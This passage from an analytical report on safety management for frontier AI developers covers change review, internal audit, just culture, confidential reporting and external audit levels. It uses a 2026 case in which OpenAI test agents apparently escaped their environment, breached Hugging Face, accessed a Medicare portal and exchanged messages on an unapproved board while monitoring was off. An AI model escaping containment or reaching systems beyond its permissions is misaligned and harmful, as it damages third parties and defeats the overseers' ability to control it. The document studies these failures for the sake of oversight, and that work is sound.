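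Developers make such changes constantly, so the depth of review can vary with the change. A training run may save hundreds of checkpoints, and a full review of each would stop the research. The developer could instead approve a whole class of checkpoints in advance, for use without tools and inside a closed environment, and require a new review only when someone wants to go beyond those conditions. A short checklist would be enough for small changes, while a new model with internet access would need the safety head's approval.

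Small changes can also combine to create a serious risk. Suppose an agent gets web search in March, email in April and permission to run overnight in May. Each review compares the agent with the previous month's version and finds little to worry about. Nobody considers that the agent could now read a malicious page and email out confidential files overnight. A quarterly review should therefore compare the agent with the original system description and consider all the changes together.

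### Making the fixes last

Continuous improvement means turning findings into lasting fixes, so each one needs an owner, a due date and a later check that the fix worked. Gomez and colleagues describe an illustrative finding that incident logs keep too little of each conversation. The developer's normal retention schedule deletes important data before investigators can use it, so the company cannot determine why an incident happened, and it may happen again. The auditors recommend keeping flagged sessions for longer, for example 90 days.

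Changing the retention setting may not fix the problem, so somebody has to open a flagged session two months later and check whether the conversation is still there.

The developer also has to improve the checks themselves. When a customer, a journalist or another company discovers a problem first, the developer should record both the problem and the fact that its own checks missed it. Developers are likely to skip the second because the first is more urgent and easier to declare solved.

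### Internal audit

The people who run the monitors and review the changes can do those jobs badly, or tell the board there are no problems when there are. Internal audit exists to check them. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes it as a specific unit that evaluates the company's risk management, control and governance. The unit is independent of senior management and reports to the board, typically to its audit committee.

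Schuett places the unit in the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing risk work inside a company. The first line is the teams that build and sell the product and manage its risks. The second line supports and challenges them, and internal audit is the third. Internal audit's reporting line to the board matters because non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that assessment, which may, for instance, rest on a flawed method.

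At an AI developer, internal auditors could ask why the company tests for some dangerous capabilities and not others. They could sit in when researchers discuss test results, since people who want to release a model may play down worrying results. They could use meetings, interviews and documents to find out whether the company follows its safety framework in practice or only completes the paperwork. Staff could also report misconduct to them.

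Gomez and colleagues sort the possible audits into three levels:

| Level | A question for the auditor | How quickly findings go out of date | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the tests for dangerous capabilities reflect real behaviour? | Quickly | High |
| System | Does the monitoring produce alerts that staff can act on? | Moderately | Medium |
| Governance | Did the right people approve the release, with the right information? | Slowly | Low |

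Governance audits are the cheapest, but they can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident policies but left known software flaws unpatched before a major data breach in 2017. A new audit unit should probably start at the system level. Computer security auditors already have many of the necessary skills, and outside evaluators already do some of the work on models.

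Gomez and colleagues favour employing a head of internal audit who can bring in outside specialists. The most sensitive material then stays with employees, while the specialists supply skills and some credibility. A company can change this arrangement over time. The British bank Monzo, for example, started in 2018 with a fully outsourced audit function and had moved most of it in-house by 2024. AI researchers who join the audit unit should not audit controls they recently helped to design.

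Under professional standards, internal auditors reassess the company's risks at least once a year, and they typically audit high-risk areas annually. Major releases come about every 110 days, so an annual audit of model testing would miss most of them. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend additional rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks and give more limited assurance. They also see a role for continuous automated checks, although someone has to check that the automation works.

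Internal auditors normally have unrestricted access to records, systems and staff. At an AI developer, wider access to model weights increases the risk of theft. But to check whether monitoring was on, an auditor needs logs and configuration files more than weights. If auditors get only policies and procedures, they can judge whether a control is well designed but not whether it works. For the most sensitive material, Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms and monitored, time-limited sessions. Where even these are impossible, auditors should state that they can offer only limited assurance.

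Schuett found no frontier developer that seemed to have an internal audit unit, though he relied on public information. SaferAI's later low scores for internal audit suggest slow progress. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to assign responsibility for giving the board assurance about risk management, but each company can decide how to organize this.

Schuett also accepts that internal audit has limits. It slows work down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, and he thinks internal audit would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods and delayed the release by further weeks or months. Executives can influence the auditors informally. Few people know both auditing and frontier AI, and a weak team will miss poor practices. Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention,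 but this may be partly because well-run companies are more likely to invest in it.

The limits of internal checks are reasons to add outside checks while keeping the internal ones. Executives who can pressure an internal auditor can put at least as much pressure on the safety team, which reports to them.

### What should have caught the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, several models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to an internal research model and said the models were operating under reduced safeguards.

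A management-of-change review was the earliest chance to prevent the breach. Weakening the safeguards on a highly capable model should trigger such a review, even for a test. The reviewers would have had to ask how the model was being monitored instead. OpenAI had left its monitoring off because it underestimated the model, which shows why the review should not depend on someone first judging a model dangerous.

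OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the guardrails the company already uses in production, on models available to customers, would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI reached this conclusion after the event, when it knew what to look for, and detection would have helped only if someone had acted on it. But if the conclusion is right, OpenAI had weaker protections for its own research on a more dangerous model than for its customers' use of its models.

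Performance monitoring had weeks to catch the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face breach. The behaviour emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the breach, according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. A company that misses such signs needs better logs and monitors, while one that sees them and doesn't act needs a named person who must respond and an alert level that requires an immediate response.

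METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. Anyone assigned to monitor traffic between agents would probably have noticed something unusual, even from a rough count.

OpenAI found part of the problem itself. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how the company finished an internal investigation and asked Hugging Face to revoke the affected credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI learned only then that it was responsible for the attack. OpenAI's technical report lists centralising incident response among the planned remedies. This suggests that information about earlier events was scattered among teams, which would have made a pattern hard to see.

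Internal audit would probably have been too slow to stop the July test once it was under way. An audit earlier in the year could have found that research models ran without monitoring, but only if the audit plan covered research as well as released products. The order of audits also matters. In Gomez and colleagues' sample plan, auditors test dangerous-capability evaluations in the first quarter, safety classifiers in the second and incident response in the third. A developer following that schedule in 2026 would have started checking its incident response in July, the month of the breach.

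There are two fair defences of OpenAI. First, it called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security, and no internal check would have removed the models' tendency to act as they did. Second, warning signs are much easier to recognise afterwards, because a research company sees a lot of strange behaviour that leads nowhere. The second defence partly answers the criticism that OpenAI missed the signs. It is a much weaker answer to the lack of monitoring, because a rule that every capable model must be monitored does not require anyone to predict which one will cause trouble.

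The evidence about the months before the breach also comes mainly from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis, but that OpenAI had asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. Security advisers quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) say that OpenAI's report leaves open which standards, controls and governance structures the industry should adopt.

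### What should have caught the Medicare access

On 18 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. OpenAI learned of this only in August and reported it on 10 September, 84 days after the event. The delays are very different in the two cases:

| Incident | Start of the event | OpenAI learned of its role | Delay in learning | Further delay before OpenAI reported it |
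|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | 1 day |
| Medicare | 18 June | August | 44 to 74 days | 10 to 40 days |

Performance monitoring should have caught the Medicare access. Comparing the outside systems the agents reached each day with a list of permitted ones doesn't require a theory of how the models think. The "days from an event to its discovery" indicator would also have shown a serious weakness as soon as OpenAI discovered the access, whether or not the agents had done any harm.

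Discovering the access promptly might have had a much larger benefit. If OpenAI had known on 19 June that its agents had reached a government system, it would have had 22 days to restrict them before the attack on Hugging Face began. It might not have done so, since it did not act on other signs. But unauthorised access to an outside system is a precursor that an SMS should treat as a reason to stop and investigate.

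Continuous improvement offered another chance to find earlier cases, because a developer that discovers a new kind of failure should search its old logs for it. OpenAI had reason to start such a search on 20 July. If such a search turned up the Medicare access in August, this part of its internal assurance worked, though slowly. If someone came across the access by accident, OpenAI had fixed the failure it knew about without checking whether it had happened before.

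The delay between learning of an incident and reporting it is a separate weakness, and better monitoring would not shorten it. Investigators need time to establish what happened, but a developer can file a first report and note that the facts are incomplete. OpenAI published its first statement on Hugging Face the day after it learned of its role, and eight days later it was still working with outside advisers to confirm what the models had done (OpenAI, 2026). An SMS should set a deadline for the first report in advance, so that the people handling an embarrassing incident do not decide how long to withhold it.

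## Training, reporting and safety culture

Logs and monitors don't capture much of what staff know. An engineer who switches off a monitor for a test and forgets to turn it back on until the next morning has learned that the control depends on memory. If she expects to be punished for reporting this, the company may never find out. Safety promotion, the last of the four SMS components, should teach staff to recognise hazards and give them good reason to report them.

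### Training and lessons for each role

Part 5 requires a company to train people to the level of competence that their duties in the SMS demand, so one annual course for everybody is not enough. An AI developer's programme might include these exercises:

| Role | What to practise | Evidence that the training worked |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers on duty | Stopping an agent in an unannounced drill | Time from the alert to the stop |
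| Researchers | Reading the records of an old run and deciding when to stop it | Agreement with what investigators later concluded |
| Alert reviewers | Finding test alerts hidden among real ones | Share of test alerts found |
| Managers | Hearing a report about a mistake in their own team | What reporters later say about their treatment |
| Directors | Questioning a risk estimate with a planted error | Whether they find the error |

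Attendance is easier to record than any of these results, but it says very little about what people would do on a Saturday night.

Part 5 also requires a company to tell employees about hazards relevant to their work, and to explain why it has taken a safety action or changed a procedure. Explanations matter because people tend to drop rules that seem pointless. An engineer who knows that missing logs once ruined an investigation is less likely to cut how long logs are kept to save storage.

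### Honest mistakes and recklessness

Staff will report few mistakes if the company punishes every one, but it still needs to punish people who knowingly endanger others. Safety specialists call this middle course a just culture. EU aviation law defines it as one in which staff are not punished for actions in keeping with their training and experience, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated.

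Suppose that an engineer leaves a monitor off overnight. The right response depends on why.

| Reason | Response |
|---|---|
| The engineer forgot after a long test | No penalty; the monitor now switches itself back on |
| The whole team leaves it off to save time | Coaching for the team, and a faster monitor |
| A manager had ordered it back on, and the engineer ignored the order to finish a benchmark | Discipline |

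The outcome should not determine how the engineer is treated, because the agent might escape after the honest mistake and do nothing after the reckless one. A common check is to ask whether a colleague with the same training would probably have done the same thing. If so, replacing the engineer would leave the hazard in place.

### How aviation's confidential reporting works

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

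The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over the job. US aviation now has several programmes that work together:

| Programme | Who receives the information | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) | NASA | The FAA may not use a report for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes |
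| Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) | A committee with one member each from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union | Accepted reports lead to correction rather than punishment |
| Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) | MITRE, a nonprofit that runs the system for the FAA | Analysts work with data stripped of identities, and the FAA may not use it for enforcement |

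Reports to NASA are confidential but not anonymous, so an analyst can phone the pilot with questions before NASA removes the name and returns the identification slip. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, the slip proves that the pilot reported it. The FAA then waives the penalty if the pilot reported within ten days, the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, the pilot was competent, and the FAA had found no other violation by the pilot in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

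An ASAP committee sees the reporter's own account and has to agree on what to do. It rejects reports that involve crime, substance abuse or deliberate falsification. Airlines then contribute ASAP reports and flight data to ASIAS. There, an airline can compare its rate of unstable approaches, for example, with the industry rate, but it cannot look up a named competitor.

### What an equivalent for AI would need

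A similar reporting system for AI would need an organization to receive reports that neither employs the people reporting nor regulates their employers. It would also need legal limits on how authorities may use the reports, with exceptions for crime and recklessness. Companies would have to agree on common terms, as JetBlue's departments did. Otherwise, analysts could not tell when two developers were using different terms, such as "sandbox escape" and "scope violation", for the same kind of incident.

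Reports from AI developers would be much harder to anonymize than reports from pilots. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, while perhaps six people at one company know about a particular training method. A report that describes the method identifies the company and nearly identifies the author. The organization that receives the report could publish only the general lesson, but other developers might then have too little to act on. Reports on how an agent got past a monitor would also interest attackers.

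These difficulties affect publishing reports more than collecting them. An organization that received a dozen confidential reports of monitors left off during tests could warn every developer to check its own monitors, without describing any model.

### What developers have now

Existing reporting channels at AI developers are mostly for whistleblowers, people who accuse their company of wrongdoing. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, with a hotline for anonymous reports, and Anthropic sends its board quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance. An engineer who wants to report that she left a monitor off needs a channel that protects people who admit their own mistakes.

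California's SB-53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not retaliate against these employees for disclosing information to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators are not among the listed recipients, so the law probably doesn't protect disclosures to them. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the reporter monthly updates. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

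Such laws mostly help through the courts, after the damage is done. Sanford Heisler's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed in June, alleges that xAI unlawfully retaliated against an employee who had advocated safeguards. The complaint gives one side's account, and even a successful plaintiff may spend years proving a claim.

Sharing between companies is also at an early stage. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Such an exchange could have carried a warning like the one TWA never got. But the companies choose what to send, and the agreement does not create a pool of staff reports like the one in ASIAS. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that OpenAI went further on its own on 16 September 2026, with a framework for disclosing incidents "even when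 significance is uncertain".

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information outside its procedures (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*). Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang had all worked on safety, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

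OpenAI said in its fuller statement of 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and a breach of trust beyond what the three fired safety researchers had described (quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

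Two of the three fired researchers say that OpenAI cited their contact with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that he was told in his exit call that he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Korbak wrote in a post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that the company told him verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

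Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove access she no longer needed, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

A Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, adds that OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak about the design of its Astra model. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. On some of the phones, they found disappearing messages in chats on the app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had contracted for its investigation. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak, and all three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but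 that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI has secrets that a competitor would want, and a company cannot later check what an employee disclosed in disappearing messages. The dismissed employees also have an interest in presenting their conduct as safety work. But OpenAI has not said publicly what they did, and they say they never received a written explanation.

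Even if OpenAI was right about the facts, the procedure was poor by the standards of a just culture. Colleagues need to know which act broke the rules to avoid repeating it, and "sensitive information" could cover almost anything an evaluator asks about. OpenAI could have given the three a written finding and let someone outside management review it, without making any secrets public. Korbak says former colleagues now fear talking to third parties and raising safety concerns. His evidence is second-hand, but such fear would be a reasonable response to an unexplained dismissal.

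Developers can write clear rules for what employees may share with outside auditors. In October, Anthropic announced that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, and said its own employees should share information with them except in listed categories such as model architectures. The three safety researchers OpenAI fired asked it for similarly clear rules in an open letter, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, but thezvi points out that the company would say so whether or not it meant it. The rules OpenAI writes will be better evidence of whether it agrees.

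*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter of 29 October from 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the failure was in how executives responded, not in employees' willingness to report problems.

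### California's allegation about culture

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient, and misled the public about them.

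OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and to its stronger safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court had ruled on the claims when the case was filed (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026)).

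An industry-wide problem could still be worse at one company because of its culture, so Pusateri's answer doesn't refute the allegation. But the state infers the culture largely from decisions that went wrong, and a company with good intentions and poor engineering might have made some of the same decisions. Internal messages about why OpenAI left safeguards off would be stronger evidence.

The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure counts cases the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. Nobody can say whether 80 is a lot without knowing how many runs OpenAI searched and how thoroughly, since a developer that never looked would have reported none.

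### Measuring culture

The same problem affects staff reports. In the 1990s, the management scholar Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight hospital units and found higher recorded error rates in units with better leadership. She attributed this to nurses there being more willing to report mistakes.

A developer can partly separate staff's willingness to report from the level of danger by comparing staff reports with a count from another source. Suppose it logs 50 unsafe events in the spring, and staff report 10 of them. In the summer, staff report 40 of the logged events.

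| Quarter | Unsafe events in the logs | Of these, reported by staff | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Summer, if reporting improved | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Summer, if danger increased | 200 | 40 | 20% |

The number of reports quadruples in both versions of the summer, but it is good news only in the first.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many events both sources missed. Suppose staff reported 30 events in the spring, 20 of which were not in the logs. The logs then contained a third of the events that staff noticed. If the logs caught the same share of all events, the 50 logged events imply a total of about 150, of which 80 appeared in neither source. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the two sources are independent, but obvious events tend to appear in both, so the true total is probably higher.

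Anonymous surveys reach people who otherwise stay silent about hazards. It is better to ask whether someone saw a hazard in the past three months and whether they reported it than to ask "Do you feel safe speaking up?", which people tend to answer politely. If 60 of 300 respondents saw a hazard and 15 of those 60 did not report it, the non-reporting rate is 25%. An outside firm should run the survey and withhold results for very small teams, whose members a manager could identify. Repeating the same questions after a contested dismissal would show whether fear of speaking up had spread.

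The time taken to close a report shows how quickly the company responds, but not how well. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI's executives answered the warning about monitoring, so a simple tracker could have marked that warning closed. The developer should also ask the reporter whether the answer dealt with the problem.

### Whether a procedure can create a culture

A sceptic could say that people learn a company's values from who gets promoted and who gets dismissed, not from formal training and procedures. Sunwing had a written procedure for hazard analysis and ignored it. OpenAI had a policy on raising concerns and publicly encouraged debate, yet Korbak says his former colleagues are afraid.

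This is right about statements of values, which are easy to write, but less convincing about procedures that change what happens to a person who reports. The rule that NASA would remove their names gave American pilots a reason to trust the reporting system before they had any experience of it, even if they did not believe that the FAA had become more forgiving. A developer could do something similar by having someone other than a reporter's own managers decide whether to discipline the reporter.

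Procedures are less effective at constraining executives who hear a warning but put the release date first. A rule can require a written answer to the warning within a week, signed by someone outside the release team and copied to the board. The executives could still give a bad answer, but the board would know about it before the test went ahead.

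## What an external auditor examines and can conclude

Even a board that sees every warning and reply knows only what people inside the company have noticed. Customers, insurers and governments usually know less than the board. An external auditor can give them an independent conclusion, but its reliability depends on the quality of the evidence and criteria used.

### The parts of an engagement

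Accountants have long done this kind of work. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) is a national edition of the international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial results. Under the standard, every engagement involves at least a responsible party, an auditor and the people who will use the report. This table applies the standard to the hypothetical developer of the coding agent.

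| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Responsible party | The developer |
| Subject | How the developer approved changes to its coding agent from January to June |
| Criteria | The safety head or a named deputy approves every change before it takes effect |
| Evidence | Server logs, approval records and interviews |
| Written conclusion | The auditor's signed opinion on whether the developer followed the rule |
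| Intended users | The board and the developer's insurer |

An auditor should confirm that these parts are in place before accepting the work. If the criteria are unsuitable, or the developer restricts the work so heavily that the auditor doesn't expect to be able to reach a conclusion, the auditor must decline the engagement unless the law requires it. Consulting does not count as assurance under ISAE 3000, even if the consultant writes a report about safety.

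Evidence varies in quality. Suppose the head of agent infrastructure says that the monitor ran throughout June. A log from June is usually stronger evidence than her or his memory, and a log that the auditor takes directly from the server is stronger than a copy from the company. If the cloud provider's bill also shows charges for running the monitor every day that month, the auditor has support for the log from outside the company.

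A conclusion about a process normally covers only a stated period. An auditor who examined January to June gives no assurance that the process still worked in July.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives an opinion on whether the claim being audited is correct. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and reports only whether anything suggested a problem. ISAE 3000 does not set a percentage for the risk at either level.

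The wording shows which one the auditor gave:

- Reasonable: "In our opinion, the developer followed its approval rule in all material respects."
- Limited: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the developer broke its approval rule in any material respect."

"Material" means important enough to affect what users of the report decide. Readers can easily mistake a limited assurance conclusion for a finding that nothing is wrong, although an auditor who looked in only a few places could truthfully sign it. A limited assurance report therefore normally describes the auditor's work in more detail, so that readers can see how extensive it was.

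For reasonable assurance, the auditor must examine the company's controls over the information it reports, and cannot just ask staff whether those controls exist. For limited assurance, the auditor looks for areas where errors are likely and investigates further if something seems wrong.

An auditor's conclusion can also be qualified, meaning favourable except on a stated point, or adverse, meaning unfavourable overall. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence to conclude anything issues a disclaimer. A developer that announces "we completed an independent audit" could have received any of these results.

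### Four jobs that people call audits

In AI, "audit" can mean at least four different jobs. For each one, this table shows a favourable conclusion it could support about the invented coding agent, and what could still be wrong.

| Job | Criteria | A possible conclusion | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | A set of tasks and a pass mark | The agent stayed within its permissions in all 500 test runs | It may behave differently in real use |
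| Checking compliance with the developer's own framework | The framework's commitments | The developer ran every test it had promised before release | It may have promised the wrong tests |
| Assessing the SMS against an outside standard | For example, ICAO's twelve elements | The developer reviews changes in advance and repairs controls that fail | A sound system can still produce a bad decision about one model |
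| Reviewing a safety case | Whether the evidence supports each step of the argument | The evidence supports the claim that the filter and monitor rarely fail together | The case may omit a route to harm, or the agent may change |

Evaluators usually test models. Testing gives direct evidence about a model's behaviour, but Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results hold outside the test's specific settings. Testing also cannot show whether managers would act on a bad result.

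The most useful type of audit depends on who will use the results. An insurer that covers a developer for a year will probably care most about an audit of the SMS, because the developer may replace its models several times in that period. A hospital choosing one model for one task would learn more from a review of the safety case for that use.

Announcements rarely make these differences clear. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI named four outside organisations that would assess its work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will study models, monitoring and OpenAI's own evaluations. None of the tasks it describes includes checking whether the company followed its safety framework.

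### How a compliance review could work

A compliance review is probably the easiest of the three company-level jobs to start with, because the developer has already written the criteria. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, set out the practical choices and distinguish a compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its application are good enough for the risks. When they wrote, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had promised compliance reviews.

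In a comparison of six kinds of reviewer, none had every skill needed. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have experience of compliance work, strong reputations and secure ways to handle confidential information, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluators such as METR know frontier models well but had no experience of compliance reviews. Law firms are good at interviews, and legal privilege may protect what they find, though that could also keep the findings from the public. Consultants, security auditors and specialised AI audit firms have other gaps.

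The researchers suggest that a Big Four firm bring in an evaluator or other specialists for all but the simplest review. But when several firms share the work, it may be unclear who is responsible for a mistake.

They sort the reviewer's information into four tiers. For the invented developer's monitor, each tier would answer a different question:

- Structural information, such as an organisation chart, would show who is responsible for the monitor.
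- Procedural information, such as internal instructions and approval emails, would show when the monitor has to be on.
- Operational information, such as staff interviews, might reveal that one team switches it off during long tests.
- Technical information, such as system logs, would show how often that happens.

A reviewer who saw only the chart and the instructions would probably conclude that the developer monitors its agent.

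The reviewer also needs a way to judge compliance. The method that takes the least work is to grade each commitment as written, for example as compliant, partly compliant or noncompliant. Outsiders can follow this easily, but two reviewers may interpret a vague commitment differently.

A more exact method turns each commitment into a control framework, a list of specific measures that the reviewer can check. In one example, the objective is to keep a safety case accurate after release. The controls include two staff members assigned to monitor the case, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random sample of the controls for each objective.

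The third method is to grade how mature the company's processes are. Suppose a developer promises to forecast when its models will reach a dangerous capability. At the lowest of five levels, it makes few or no forecasts. At the third level, which is often the target, it forecasts consistently and uses the results in its decisions. The researchers think this method goes further than a compliance review needs to, since compliance requires only one level.

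A developer could publish nothing, a bare statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report with its planned fixes. It also has to decide when to hold reviews and whether a bad result will delay a release. If it can choose the date freely, it can wait until it expects a good result. If the date is fixed each year, staff may behave better only around the review. Holding a review before each major release brings that extra care when the company most needs it.

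Homewood and colleagues combine these options into three packages:

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluator | Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Method | Grade the framework as it stands | Short list of controls | Detailed list of controls |
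| Publication | A statement that the review took place | Overall result; summary for selected outsiders | Summary; detailed results for selected outsiders |
| Response to noncompliance | No delay | Some delays, until the company complies in a few key areas | Some delays, until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Yearly | Yearly |

Homewood and colleagues consider the first two packages feasible for a leading developer's first review. The minimalist one might help a board that has never checked compliance, but it would give the public almost no assurance. An accounting firm with little knowledge of AI would compare general documents with general promises, and outsiders would learn only that it had done so. The more ambitious package seems a much better starting point, mainly because it includes staff interviews and specific controls.

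An audit can help even before anyone reads the findings. Evidence from other fields suggests that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell outsiders about problems they had kept from senior managers. But a written finding that a company knew of a danger and did nothing could help prove negligence in court, which gives employees and company lawyers a reason to keep such knowledge out of the audit.

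### AAL-1 to AAL-4

Compliance reviews vary in depth. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing* rise as the auditor sees more of the company and takes less on trust. The cost figures below are the paper's rough estimates.

| Level | What it requires | What it leaves unchecked | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Typically a few weeks to a few months; tests of one system with its safeguards on and off; some internal documents and interviews | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
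| AAL-2 | Several months or more; samples of logs, decision records and interviews across teams; repeats of some company tests | Systems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampering in the hardware supply chain | Several million dollars a year |
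| AAL-4 | Continuous checks by independent teams; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in established cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI now and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These might be companies that, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best available. In January 2026, the paper estimated that AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in common methods and ways to protect secrets. It estimated that AAL-3 could be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

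At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says. In the paper's example, the auditor concludes that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This level resembles an accountant's limited assurance, and the paper acknowledges that some professions would not call such work an audit. At AAL-2, an auditor could report having repeated the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model.

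The levels also address what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor correctly judges one part of a company and readers apply the result to the whole. An auditor might examine the best-behaved product while a riskier model runs elsewhere, or examine a system whose settings change the following week. Components that are safe on their own may be dangerous together. A company may also protect its public product well but its model weights poorly.

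OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face shows how serious such an error could be. By OpenAI's account, its customer products were better guarded than the research model it was testing. An auditor who examined only the customer products in June 2026, weeks before the attack, could have reached a correct and favourable conclusion about them. An AAL-2 audit might also have missed the problem if it had not sampled research models.

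One weakness of the levels is that they combine how much of the company an auditor examined with how sure the auditor is of the result. Accountants keep these separate. An auditor might be very sure that a developer followed one procedure and know almost nothing about the rest of the company, so readers need to know the scope of an audit as well as its level.

The proposal also has no track record yet at the higher levels. Brundage and Homewood contributed to both this paper and the one on compliance reviews, so agreement between the two is not independent support for either.

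### What a sample of records can prove

An auditor can rarely examine every record. Suppose the invented developer made 2,000 releases last year, most of them small updates to its agent, and required someone with authority to approve each one beforehand. The auditor picks 59 releases at random and finds that all of them had approval.

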